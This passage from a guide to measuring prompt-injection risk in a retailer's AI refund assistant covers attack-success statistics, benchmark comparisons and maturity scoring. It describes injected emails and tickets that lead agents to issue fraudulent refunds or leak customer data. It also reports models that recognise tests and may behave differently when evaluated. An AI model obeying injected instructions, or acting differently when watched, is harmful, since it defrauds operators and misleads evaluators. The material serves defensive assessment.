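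The choice of denominator can change a success rate even more. Participants made 271,588 distinct attempts but submitted only 67,634 for judgement, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of all attempts or 12.8% of those submitted. Dziemian and colleagues report the first figure, which is reasonable because an attacker's failed drafts are still attempts. A supplier's comparison of its own rate with a competitor's is fair only if both rates use the same denominator.

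Grading errors have a large effect when successes are rare. If p is the true success rate, s is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and f is the share of failures it wrongly marks as successes, then:

observed rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If the true success rate is 2%, a grader that catches 95% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures will report 2.9%, and about a third of the successes it reports will be false. The assessor can remove those by reading every flagged case, but missed successes are harder to find. Suppose the grader flags six attempts out of 300, and the assessor reads 100 of the other 294 without finding a mistake. The unread 194 could still plausibly contain seven missed successes, more than the grader found. A short program can check all 300 attempts against the payment log, which avoids the problem.

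The test scenarios can also contain mistakes. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo and fixed various bugs in its standard scenarios. An assessor should run each scenario once with a scripted agent that carries out the attack and once with one that ignores it. If the grader doesn't mark the first run as a successful attack and the second as a failed one, the assessor shouldn't use it on the real system.

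### What six successes in 300 attempts mean

Suppose six of the 300 attempts on the retailer's assistant produce a refund. The observed rate is 2%, but another 300 attempts might produce three successes or ten. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate, calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. For small percentages the Wilson interval is a good choice:

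( p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.02 and n = 300, the interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%. The retailer's true rate could therefore be more than twice the observed one.

The more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), breaks down when there are no successes. It then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved the system perfectly secure. For zero successes, the assessor can work out the highest rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing that result:

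upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 attempts the upper bound is about 1%. Getting it down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

This bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, however large the sample. For an experiment in which 6,000 attempts failed, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.05%, but Willison (2026) notes that the failures provide no guarantee against somebody with a more sophisticated approach.

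Comparing two versions takes far more attempts than most teams expect. To detect a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂, each version needs roughly:

n = (z_a + z_b)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With z_a = 1.96, the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are the same. With z_b = 0.84, it has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. Telling a 2% attack success rate from a 4% one takes roughly 1,140 attempts per version. With only 300 each, the retailer would detect that difference about 30% of the time.

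At lower success rates, detecting a difference between models takes an impractical number of attempts. In one test of computer use, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic rightly describes the difference as indistinguishable from noise. If those were the true rates, confirming the difference would take about 17,000 attempts on each model.

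### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails with one email can send another. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% in 10 attempts and 87% in 100. A retailer that receives ten attacks a day should expect to lose money within a couple of weeks. Reporting only "98% of attacks blocked" would lead most owners to think the risk is lower.

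When CAISI staff tried each of the five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of working, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. The lower figure of 80% is evidence that some tasks were much harder to hijack than others.

Several developers' results follow the same pattern. The last column of this table shows what independent attempts at the single-attempt rate would give.

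| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% in 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% in 15 | 6% |

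The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures from the February 2026 system card, as VentureBeat reports. The GPT-5.6 results appear in the security expert Bruce Schneier's post *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The Opus 5 figures are from the Fable 5.1 system card. Fable 5.1 did even better there, with attack success rates of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen.

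Few developers publish such curves. VentureBeat compared four companies' documents from the first half of 2026 and found attack success rates by number of attempts only in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks, and Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. A buyer may have to look for independent results. Gray Swan now publishes a comparison, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the chance of a compromise across 15 different attacks. That chance ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

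The word "attempt" means different things in these results. CAISI repeated the same attacks, the latest Gray Swan comparison used different ones, and an adaptive tool may base each new attack on how the last one failed. The report should state which method the testers used, because similar-looking curves can describe very different attackers.

### When attempts are not independent

The retailer's six successes, a rate of 2%, could have come about in at least two ways. One wording may have worked on all six of its runs while the other 49 never worked, or six wordings may each have worked once in six runs.

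An attacker who found the reliable wording could collect a refund with every email, while the unreliable wordings take several emails per refund and may alert somebody. If one fake warehouse email always works, the retailer can investigate why and may find a missing check. Six occasional successes suggest a more general weakness that rewriting a prompt is unlikely to remove.

The uncertainty also differs. The Wilson formula treats all 300 attempts as separate pieces of evidence, but repeated runs of one wording tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction estimates how many independent attempts the data are worth:

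effective n = n / ( 1 + (m − 1) × ρ )

Here m is the number of runs per wording, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If every wording either always works or never works, ρ is 1 and the 300 attempts give only as much information as 50 independent ones. The 95% interval for one success in 50 is 0.4% to 10.5%, compared with the original 0.9% to 4.3%. If no attempt had succeeded, the upper bound would be nearly 6% instead of 1%.

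Attacks written by the same person also resemble one another, as do attacks on the same scenario. In the competition, five groups of near-identical texts worked across several scenarios, and in four of those groups a single participant had written all the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues report an attack success rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow appears to have been calculated as if every attempt were independent. It describes the attempts in that competition well, but another group of attackers could easily produce a rate outside it.

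Differences between scenarios explain why the curves in the table flatten. Suppose four of the retailer's scenarios have a success rate of zero and the fifth has 10%, which again averages 2%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, an attacker would almost certainly succeed in the fifth and in none of the others, so the average across scenarios would be 20% rather than 87%. The lower average does not protect the retailer, because a real attacker can choose the fifth scenario every time.

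The assessor should therefore also report the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the competition, 0.5%, but participants still succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios. In Anthropic's coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. Only 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios.

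An assessor with n attempts on a scenario and c successes can estimate the chance of at least one success in a smaller number k without running more tests:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If all six of the retailer's successes came from one scenario with 60 attempts, an attacker making ten such attempts would have about a 68% chance of at least one success. The calculation assumes the ten attempts are a random selection from the 60, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each failure.

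The assessor should rerun a successful attack, perhaps 50 times. Some wordings succeed by luck, so those chosen because they worked will look more reliable than they are. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, and many failed the second time. Against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The assessor should report the worst attack's success rate in the reruns next to the overall rate, which should still be based only on the original 300 runs.

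### Attack sets that go out of date

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute measured how much testing with known attacks can understate risk. Their red team developed new attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulations of travel, banking and workplace chat, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular system. These results are consistent with those of the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

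The Fable 5.1 system card contains a more recent example. Gray Swan's Shade, an automated tool that learns to write attacks, now has a stronger version that trained for longer on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, without its extra injection detectors:

| Model, with reasoning on | Older Shade attacker | Stronger Shade attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
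| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 under the older attacker and far less safe under the stronger one. Both attackers trained on the scenarios in the test, an advantage few real attackers would have. The fallback to Opus 4.8 also affected several results. Even so, a buyer who relied on the older figures to choose between these models would have had no warning that the ranking could reverse.

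Different test sets can also rank the same models differently at around the same time. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. For Gray Swan's benchmark, Schneier gives success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The percentages aren't comparable because OpenAI's count single attempts, but the rankings are opposite. The retailer can't determine from either set of results which of the three models would make the safest email assistant.

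Changes to a benchmark can look like changes in a model. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time in July 2026 and 4.8% in September. Between those tests, Anthropic stopped reporting some older models, which let it add nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and began testing with its fallback models switched on. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 got worse. Anthropic also leaves out models that participants attacked in the competitions that supplied the benchmark, because attacks written for a particular model tend to work better on it.

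As with regression tests, the retailer therefore needs both a persistent set of attacks and a fresh one. The persistent set contains every attack that has ever worked. To measure the headline rate, testers should write new attacks before each major release, without showing them to the developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions as another source of new attacks, particularly against models that already resist the known ones. After the release, the testers can show the developers the attacks that worked and add them to the persistent set.

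### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if its input looks like a test. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

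In an injection test, a model that treats the scenario as a likely test may check more carefully for hidden commands, which would make the measured attack success rate too low. It may also treat the refund as fake and approve it, which would make the rate too high. The evidence does not show which effect is larger for email assistants, and the answer may well differ between models.

The assessor can at least remove the obvious clues that make a test easy to recognise, such as customers called "Test User 7", addresses ending in example.com and an inbox containing only attacks. A better test mixes the attacks with copies of ordinary complaints, with personal details changed, and connects the refund tool to a dummy payment service that returns realistic responses. The assessor can then run the same attacks in an obviously artificial version of the inbox and compare the success rates. A clear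 difference would show that the setting affects the result, although detecting a small one would take as many attempts as comparing two versions of the system.

Where the model's reasoning is visible, the assessor should search it for mentions of being tested and report how often they occur. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it, so a lack of mentions proves little. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider such results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

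### What the OWASP AI Testing Guide adds

An assessor can use OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* to find tests missing from a plan. According to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, OWASP released version 1.0 in November 2025 and still classes the guide as an incubator project, its category for early-stage work. OWASP lists 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data.

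The retailer's 300 attempts fall under AITG-APP-02, the test for indirect prompt injection. The list also includes tests for the limits of an agent's behaviour (AITG-APP-06), for data leaving the system while it runs (AITG-DAT-02) and for plugins that exceed their boundaries (AITG-INF-03). An assessor can use the guide alongside a control catalogue, matching each control with a test that might show it failing. The shared names also help buyers, because a supplier that claims to have "followed the OWASP guide" should be able to say which of the 32 tests it ran, on which version, and what happened.

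However, following the guide does not guarantee a useful measurement. Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) based the test cases in *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* on the guide's method. Each case contained the attacker's instruction, a trigger meant to override the system's limits, such as role play or disguised text, and the malicious intent. The retailer could usefully copy this structure, since it lets testers change the trigger while keeping the intent the same.

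The study used only ten prompts for each of ten kinds of risk. One model scored 70% on prompt injection and another 100%, but their 95% intervals overlap (40% to 89% and 72% to 100%). Shahin and Alsmadi also asked each model whether a prompt was safe, instead of giving it a task and recording what it did. A model that answers "unsafe" may still follow the same text when it arrives in an email. Because every prompt in the set was an attack, a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

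### Setting a release threshold

The system's owner should set the limit before seeing the results and base it on the potential harm. Suppose ten fraudulent emails arrive each day and each successful one costs £180. At a 2% success rate, the retailer would lose about £13,000 a year, and at 4.3%, the top of the interval, about £28,000. These estimates depend on the number of attacks, which an attack test can't measure. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's results are rates in a test environment, not the probability of a breach in production.

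The number of attacks may also rise once one succeeds. If a reliable wording spreads among fraudsters, ten emails a day could become a thousand, and the estimate based on 2% would be far too low. If refunds have a daily limit, the owner can instead decide whether the retailer could afford to pay out the full limit on several days before anyone stopped the attack.

The top of the confidence interval, not just the observed rate, should be below the limit. With a limit of 5%, the retailer's six successes in 300 would pass, provided the attempts were close to independent. With a limit of 3%, they would fail, although the observed rate is only 2%. Meeting the 3% limit would require three or fewer successes in 300. This rule also encourages careful testing, since a team can narrow the interval by running more attempts and can't pass just by running very few.

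Teams can undermine a threshold by repeating the test until they like the result. Suppose the rule were simply "no more than six successes in 300". A system with a true attack success rate of 3% would pass about 20% of the time. If the team ran the test five times and reported only the best result, the system would pass about 68% of the time. The assessor should ask for every run since the last release, including any stopped early, and the reason for any rerun.

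One limit for the whole system is rarely enough. The retailer might accept an interval reaching 5% for refunds under a daily cap, but require that no single wording work in more than a tenth of its reruns. It might also set a minimum for the share of honest complaints the assistant resolves. For irreversible harm, such as disclosing customers' home addresses, a limit on the success rate cannot replace the code that restricts where account details go. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, even though training has made such attacks much harder.

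## Turning the evidence into a level and checking what the level is worth

The retailer now has a map of its email assistant and direct tests of the surrounding code. The model still approves refunds, and attacks targeting them have a 2% success rate. The board wants to know what maturity level this evidence supports.

A conventional criterion for this subject is "injection flaws are found and fixed", which a team can demonstrate with scan results and closed tickets. The retailer should keep it for SQL injection and for bugs such as paying the same refund twice, but prompt injection needs a criterion based on different evidence.

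### An injection criterion an assessor can check

The levels below are illustrative and don't come from any published maturity model. They are cumulative, so an organisation must meet every lower level before claiming a higher one.

| Level | What the organisation has done | Evidence the assessor collects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody can show which untrusted text reaches the model | None |
| 1 | Staff have mapped every path from an untrusted writer to a harmful action | A dated map, and logged inputs from real conversations in which every passage matches a row of the map |
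| 2 | On each path, code outside the model blocks the harm or caps the total loss | The code, and the results of calling each tool directly with the arguments an attacker would want |
| 3 | Testers attack whatever remains possible with new, adaptive attacks, and the top of the confidence interval is below a limit set beforehand | The dated limit, and a log of every run with the system version, the success rate and its interval |
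| 4 | A person with the authority to refuse has accepted the remaining risk, and a release that exceeds the limit can't go ahead | A signed acceptance with an expiry date, and the record of a blocked release or of a rehearsal with a deliberately weakened version |

Limits come before attack testing because they also work against attacks that nobody has tried. If the attack success rate were measured first, it would be out of date once the limits were added.

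The retailer has a good map, so it meets Level 1. It fails Level 2 because its code caps each refund at £200 but doesn't limit how many refunds the assistant can issue. The 300 test attempts can't make up for that. They would only partly meet Level 3 anyway, since the testers wrote most of the wordings in advance instead of adjusting them to the assistant's replies.

The retailer is at Level 1, which may seem harsh for a team that has done more testing than most. It could reach Level 2 within a week by adding a daily limit on the total refunded, which takes only a few lines of code, if every other path on the map has a block or a cap. The assessor should show the evidence for every level next to the result, so the board can see both the testing already done and the missing limit.

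A second assessor should reach the same level from the same evidence. If the two disagree, the wording probably needs revising. For instance, they might disagree over whether a phishing message sent from the retailer's address counts as a harmful action when the retailer loses no money. The retailer should settle that in writing before anyone scores the system.

### The retailer's score under the SANS rules

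The illustrative criterion covers one weakness in one system. For the whole programme, the board could use the SANS model, in which each of the fifteen answers scores from 0 to 5. The wording varies by question, but a 2 usually means partial or informal work, a 3 means a documented process, a 4 adds measurement or automation, and a 5 means the organisation works continuously or ahead of new threats.

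Cochran gives the default weights for the three pillars:

overall score = 0.35 × Protect + 0.30 × Utilize + 0.35 × Govern

Suppose we generously score the retailer 5 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 2 for Govern. The weighted average is 1.75 + 1.50 + 0.70 = 3.95, which is close to Stage 4. But the Governance Floor Rule limits the overall stage to one above the Govern stage, so the retailer can't get more than Stage 3. The Minimum Pillar Rule sets the same kind of limit based on the lowest pillar, which here is also Govern.

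The retailer therefore ends at Stage 3 whether SANS rounds 3.95 up or down. Other industry profiles also put it at Stage 3. The average falls to 3.80 under the government and defence profile, which gives Govern 40% of the weight, and to 3.65 under the education and research profile, which gives it 45%.

Apart from rounding, the Governance Floor Rule adds nothing to the Minimum Pillar Rule. The lowest pillar can never score higher than Govern, so a limit based on the lowest pillar is always at least as strict. The separate rule draws attention to governance, which may be why SANS includes it.

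The caps sensibly correct an average in which two 5s would otherwise obscure a 2. Microsoft's *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model* goes further and advises against calculating any overall score, because a single number can mask critical gaps. It recommends a radar chart with one spoke for each pillar. Microsoft's model grades adoption rather than security, but the advice suits the retailer too. "Protect 5, Utilize 5, Govern 2" shows the board that governance needs work, while "Stage 3" could also describe a company with three moderate scores and quite different problems.

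### The retailer on OWASP's matrix

OWASP's adoption model gives a coloured cell, rather than an average, based on the assistant's adoption tier and the organisation's governance level. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports how Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who co-led the work, explained the colours. In green cells, governance matches the deployment. In yellow cells, security and governance teams may not see everything the agent does. In red cells, which Fogel advises organisations to avoid, the agent is running without the governance it needs.

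The retailer's governance is probably at Level 1. It keeps good logs and tests its assistant, which would help it reach Level 2, but that level also requires formal policies, human approval for high-impact decisions and a named owner. A Govern score of 2 on the SANS scale typically means that there is an owner who lacks formal authority and that AI risks are not in a formal register.

The tier is harder to settle. The retailer's engineers built the assistant, which suggests AT5, the tier for a custom agent whose identity, tools and boundaries the organisation controls. But the refund tool is made up of the retailer's own code and a payment company's service that the code calls. If the assessor counts the tool as internal, because the retailer wrote the code that decides which requests to pass on, AT5 fits. If the assessor counts it as external, the retailer doesn't control all of the agent's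 tools, so the definition of AT5 doesn't quite apply and the assessor has to check the higher tiers in the full grid, which may require stronger governance.

The assessor can decide by asking who could change what the tool does without the retailer's approval. If the payment company could add an action, such as changing a customer's card details, and the assistant's credential would permit it, the tool is external for this purpose. If the retailer's code holds the credential and exposes only refunds, the tool is internal. The assessor should record the reason next to the tier, because another assessor could reasonably choose differently.

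The clerk's homemade agent is rated separately on the matrix, as AT0 (shadow AI), until someone approves it. Cycode notes that OWASP expects organisations to eliminate this tier rather than govern it. If the retailer approved the agent and kept it on its low-code platform, it would become AT3. According to Cycode, the full grid has 45 cells, and a few tiers are marked "do not deploy" at every governance level below 3. The assessor should therefore take the cell's colour from OWASP's current matrix instead of guessing it from the tier names.

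If the cell is red, the retailer could cut the assistant's permissions in an afternoon by making it draft refunds for clerks to approve. But the assistant might stay in the same cell, because AT5 depends on who built and controls the assistant. A note beside the grid has to explain that the assistant can now do less harm.

Neither axis records who checked the retailer's claims. Saleme's *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* compares two organisations that both place themselves at Level 3. One relies on its internal testers' word and the other on an independent assessment with published evidence, yet both fall in the same cell. Saleme proposes a third axis with five classes of evidence, from reading the documentation (E1) to confirming that the agent keeps different contexts apart (E5). Each class limits how strong a claim the organisation may make.

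Saleme's second and third classes of evidence, E2 and E3, are useful for the refund tool. Suppose the assessor requests a refund for an order with no return, and the tool responds "refused". That is E2 evidence, which shows only how the tool responded. To claim that the retailer prevents such refunds, the assessor also needs E3 evidence, from checking the payment company's settlement record to confirm that no money moved. Without this check, the assessor could miss a tool that reports an error but pays the refund anyway.

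### How a high score can hide an unsafe path

The SANS caps depend on whole-pillar scores, which can hide a serious weakness inside one pillar. Suppose the retailer scores 4 on every question except the one about agents' credentials, where it scores 0 because its agents share staff accounts. If each pillar score is the plain average of its five answers, Protect falls to 3.2 and the overall score to 3.72. The caps still permit Stage 4 when the lowest pillar score is 3.2, and the retailer would reach it if SANS rounds the overall score to the nearest whole number.

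Letting every agent use a staff account has lowered the retailer's score by 0.28 of a point. On the map, that weakness could connect a stranger's email to every action the staff can take.

A better answer to the same question may not close the path either. *Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a ticket containing a customer's question and, below it, an instruction to include another customer's account details in the reply. The agent complies because the instruction is well formed and the agent's token, the credential it presents to other software, has the required permission.

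That agent could still score a 3 on the SANS Institute's question about credentials. The score requires credentials to be "scoped", and a token limited to the customer database is scoped in the sense that it can't open the payroll system. But it can still read every customer's record, so an assessor has to compare the scope with the task, which here involves one customer at a time.

A system can also score high and still have an unsafe path if the inventory misses an agent, such as the clerk's. Every answer about the official assistant could be accurate and well documented, but none of that evidence would cover the clerk's agent, which reads the same inbox and can refund £1,000 at a time.

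For this reason, some findings should block a system's release whatever the programme's score. The assessor should not recommend release if one successful injection could expose many customers' data or pay out an unlimited sum. The retailer's missing daily limit is such a finding. The retailer's programme may still deserve Stage 3, but the refund tool should stay off until the limit is in place.

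### Accepting or refusing the remaining risk

Suppose the retailer caps the assistant's refunds at a total of £1,000 a day. The assistant will still sometimes pay a dishonest customer, so somebody has to decide whether that is tolerable.

US government agencies assign this decision to an "authorizing official," who, under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), accepts the risk of operating a system and can't delegate that acceptance. A retailer needs someone with the same powers, but not necessarily the title. The head of customer service is a reasonable choice if that person can switch the tool off and the refunds come out of their budget. The developers want to release their work and the assessor bears none of the loss, so neither should decide.

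The retailer scored low on Govern, and its 2 on the SANS question about accountability implies that the AI owner lacks formal authority. If so, that person's signature doesn't commit the company to anything until the board grants that authority.

A useful acceptance fits on one page. For the refund tool, it might contain:

- **The risk:** a dishonest email persuades the assistant to refund an order whose goods never came back.
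- **The evidence:** six successes in 300 attempts, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 4.3%, and the most reliable wording's success rate when testers reran it.
- **The largest loss:** £1,000 a day.
- **The conditions:** the tool switches off automatically after two days in a row at the limit, and any change of model ends the acceptance.
- **The decision:** the owner's name, the date and an expiry date no more than six months away.

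With only the daily limit, the retailer would lose £365,000 if a reliable wording spread among fraudsters and they reached the limit every day for a year. The automatic switch stops the loss at £2,000 until somebody turns the tool back on.

The owner must be able to refuse and must know what refusing would involve. Here, clerks would have to approve each refund, which might add two hours of work a day. The owner can weigh that extra work against the expected fraud and decide. If the launch date is already public and nobody would let the owner refuse, the signature only records who will be held responsible if something goes wrong.

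The owner can accept the loss of the retailer's money, but disclosing customers' home addresses would harm people who had no part in that decision. Data protection law may also require safeguards for those addresses, and a manager's approval can't replace them.

SANS also gives credit for the records behind such a decision. An organisation needs AI risks on its formal risk register to score 3 on risk management, and a quantitative method with a defined risk appetite to score 4. A separate question covers whether the organisation can trace the chain of authority from a person's authorisation to an agent's action after something goes wrong. The retailer would need to link a fraudulent refund to the assistant's version, the limit in force and the acceptance that permitted both.

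### Whether scores predict breaches

A buyer who prefers a Stage 4 supplier to a Stage 2 supplier assumes the first will have fewer breaches. Researchers have tested related assumptions in conventional security, with encouraging but limited results.

Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, trained a classifier on 258 features of an organisation's network that an outsider can measure, such as badly configured servers and malicious traffic from its addresses. The classifier identified 90% of the organisations that later had a reported incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Measurable security practice therefore helps predict later breaches.

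An organisation that the classifier flags is much less than 90% likely to have a reported incident. If 20 of every 1,000 organisations have one in a year, the classifier would flag 18 of them along with 98 that have none, so only about one flagged organisation in six would have an incident.

In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan came closer to testing a maturity questionnaire by comparing companies' answers about their own controls with cyber insurance claims. Companies that used hardening techniques, which remove unnecessary features and insecure settings from their systems, were nearly six times less likely to have had an incident. Even companies that used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data were only 1.4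 times less likely to have had one.

These are correlations among companies that buy insurance, and a company that hardens its systems probably does many other things well. Still, if one control is associated with a sixfold difference and another with a much smaller one, a score that counts both equally discards useful information. Neither study tested whether moving up a maturity level reduces breaches.

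For AI agents, even this kind of evidence is missing. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* quotes Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, on a new standard called AIUC-1. Koyejo acknowledged that no large long-term studies yet compare incident rates between organisations that follow technically specific frameworks and those that rely on broader governance. He thinks the field is too young for a controlled comparison.

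Koyejo expects specific controls to do better and cites multifactor authentication, which in his view reduced breaches in ways that policy commitments could not. Marsh McLennan's figures suggest that this example supports his case less than it seems to. The early benefits he reports for technically grounded standards are faster purchasing, clearer audit preparation and less friction when companies deploy agents in regulated settings. These are real commercial benefits, but none of them is a lower rate of incidents. Koyejo also co-founded Virtue AI, which published a case study on applying such controls.

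A proper study would need many organisations. If 10% of organisations with low scores and 5% of those with high scores had a serious agent incident each year, the study would have to follow about 430 organisations in each group for a year to detect the difference with 80% power, using the formula for comparing two attack success rates. All of them would have to use the same version of the same maturity model and the same definition of an incident.

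Researchers would also have to correct for differences in detection. A company with full logs and regular reviews will find injections that a company without logs never notices, so the more mature company could look less secure in a simple comparison. Independent testers could reduce this problem by sending the same attacks to every company and checking what happened. This would measure how well each system resists attacks without relying on anyone to notice an incident, but it would not measure how often real attackers try.

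Until someone runs such a study, a higher level is a reasonable but weak sign that a supplier's agents are safer. A buyer should give it much less weight than a test of the product.

### How far to trust self-reported scores

Most maturity scores start with a company's answers about itself. The best evidence on those answers comes from surveys of what companies know about their own use of AI. Cycode surveyed 400 organisations, all of which had AI-generated code in their products, and only 19% claimed complete visibility of where and how they used AI. Help Net Security cites another survey in which 21% of executives reported complete visibility of what their agents could access and do.

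In these two surveys, most companies admitted that they couldn't see everything. In others, including the one in which 90% claimed visibility and 59% confirmed or suspected unapproved AI, many were overconfident. The answers may depend on the wording, because "visibility" is easier to claim than "complete visibility". Some maturity questions are also easier to answer yes to than others, so an assessor should ask a company to list its agents before asking whether it has an inventory.

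A New Relic survey cited by Cycode gives a reason to look at what happened after code review as well as at whether review took place. Among technology decision-makers, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human code at review, while 82% reported a production failure linked to AI-generated code in the previous six months. Cycode infers that code review no longer works as a sign of maturity. The figures don't show that, because the survey as Cycode presents it gives no failure rate for human code, and a company that ships a lot of software will have failures linked to both kinds of code.

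None of these surveys compares a company's own maturity score with an independent assessor's score for the same company, which would test self-scoring directly. The retailer can run a small version of this test by picking five SANS answers at random, giving the supporting documents to someone from another department who hasn't seen the scores, and asking that person to score each answer. If the second score is lower on four of the five, the self-assessment is probably too high overall.

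SANS limits the damage by capping claims without supporting documents at 2. The cap doesn't help when a document exists but is wrong. The retailer could produce a recent inventory that lists one email agent when two are running, and the inventory itself wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Why prompt injection ranks low in the incident data

Incident records provide a check on practitioners' judgement that doesn't depend on companies scoring themselves. OWASP ran such a check for its 2026 list of the top ten risks for LLM applications. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers found that 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort by type of risk.

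Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Voters ranked misinformation (false or misleading output that people or other programs rely on) near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*.

OWASP gave the vote 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%, reasoning that one noisy year of data shouldn't overturn practitioners' judgement. Prompt injection stayed first, a result that a weighted average of ranks would not obviously produce. A risk ranked first by voters and eleventh by incidents would average 3.5, behind a risk ranked second by both, which would average 2. The vote and the incidents agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. OWASP must therefore have combined the two in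 some other way, perhaps by using the size of each risk's vote instead of its rank. An assessor shouldn't read the final order as a count of incidents with a small correction.

OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect". It says teams fight prompt injection so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", so the count understates the risk. Ye and colleagues provide some support for this, since nearly all the models they tested almost always resisted a standard malicious command. If most real attackers copy known attacks, most of them will fail and leave no incident to record.

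But defence alone is a poor explanation, because the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested mostly failed against attackers who adapted. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If that is right and many capable attackers are trying, successful attacks should be common. Practitioners rank sensitive information disclosure second, so they presumably work hard to prevent it too, yet it appears often in the record. OWASP would need to explain why prevention keeps one risk largely out of the record but not the other.

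Under-reporting could produce the same gap. Public vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many customers use, so if a stranger tricks the retailer's own assistant, there is no shared product to list. The retailer also has little reason to publicise the loss and may not even notice it, since a refund obtained with a fake warehouse email looks much like an ordinary one. Misinformation is far more visible because the person who receives a false answer can see it and complain.

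Classification may hide further cases of prompt injection. If an email makes an assistant reveal another customer's address, the cause is prompt injection and the effect is disclosure, but a short public record may describe only the effect. OWASP also puts risks from models that act as agents on a separate list, so a classifier could choose the wrong list. Researchers could test this explanation by tracing the causes of a few hundred incidents filed under disclosure or excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model too much power to act.

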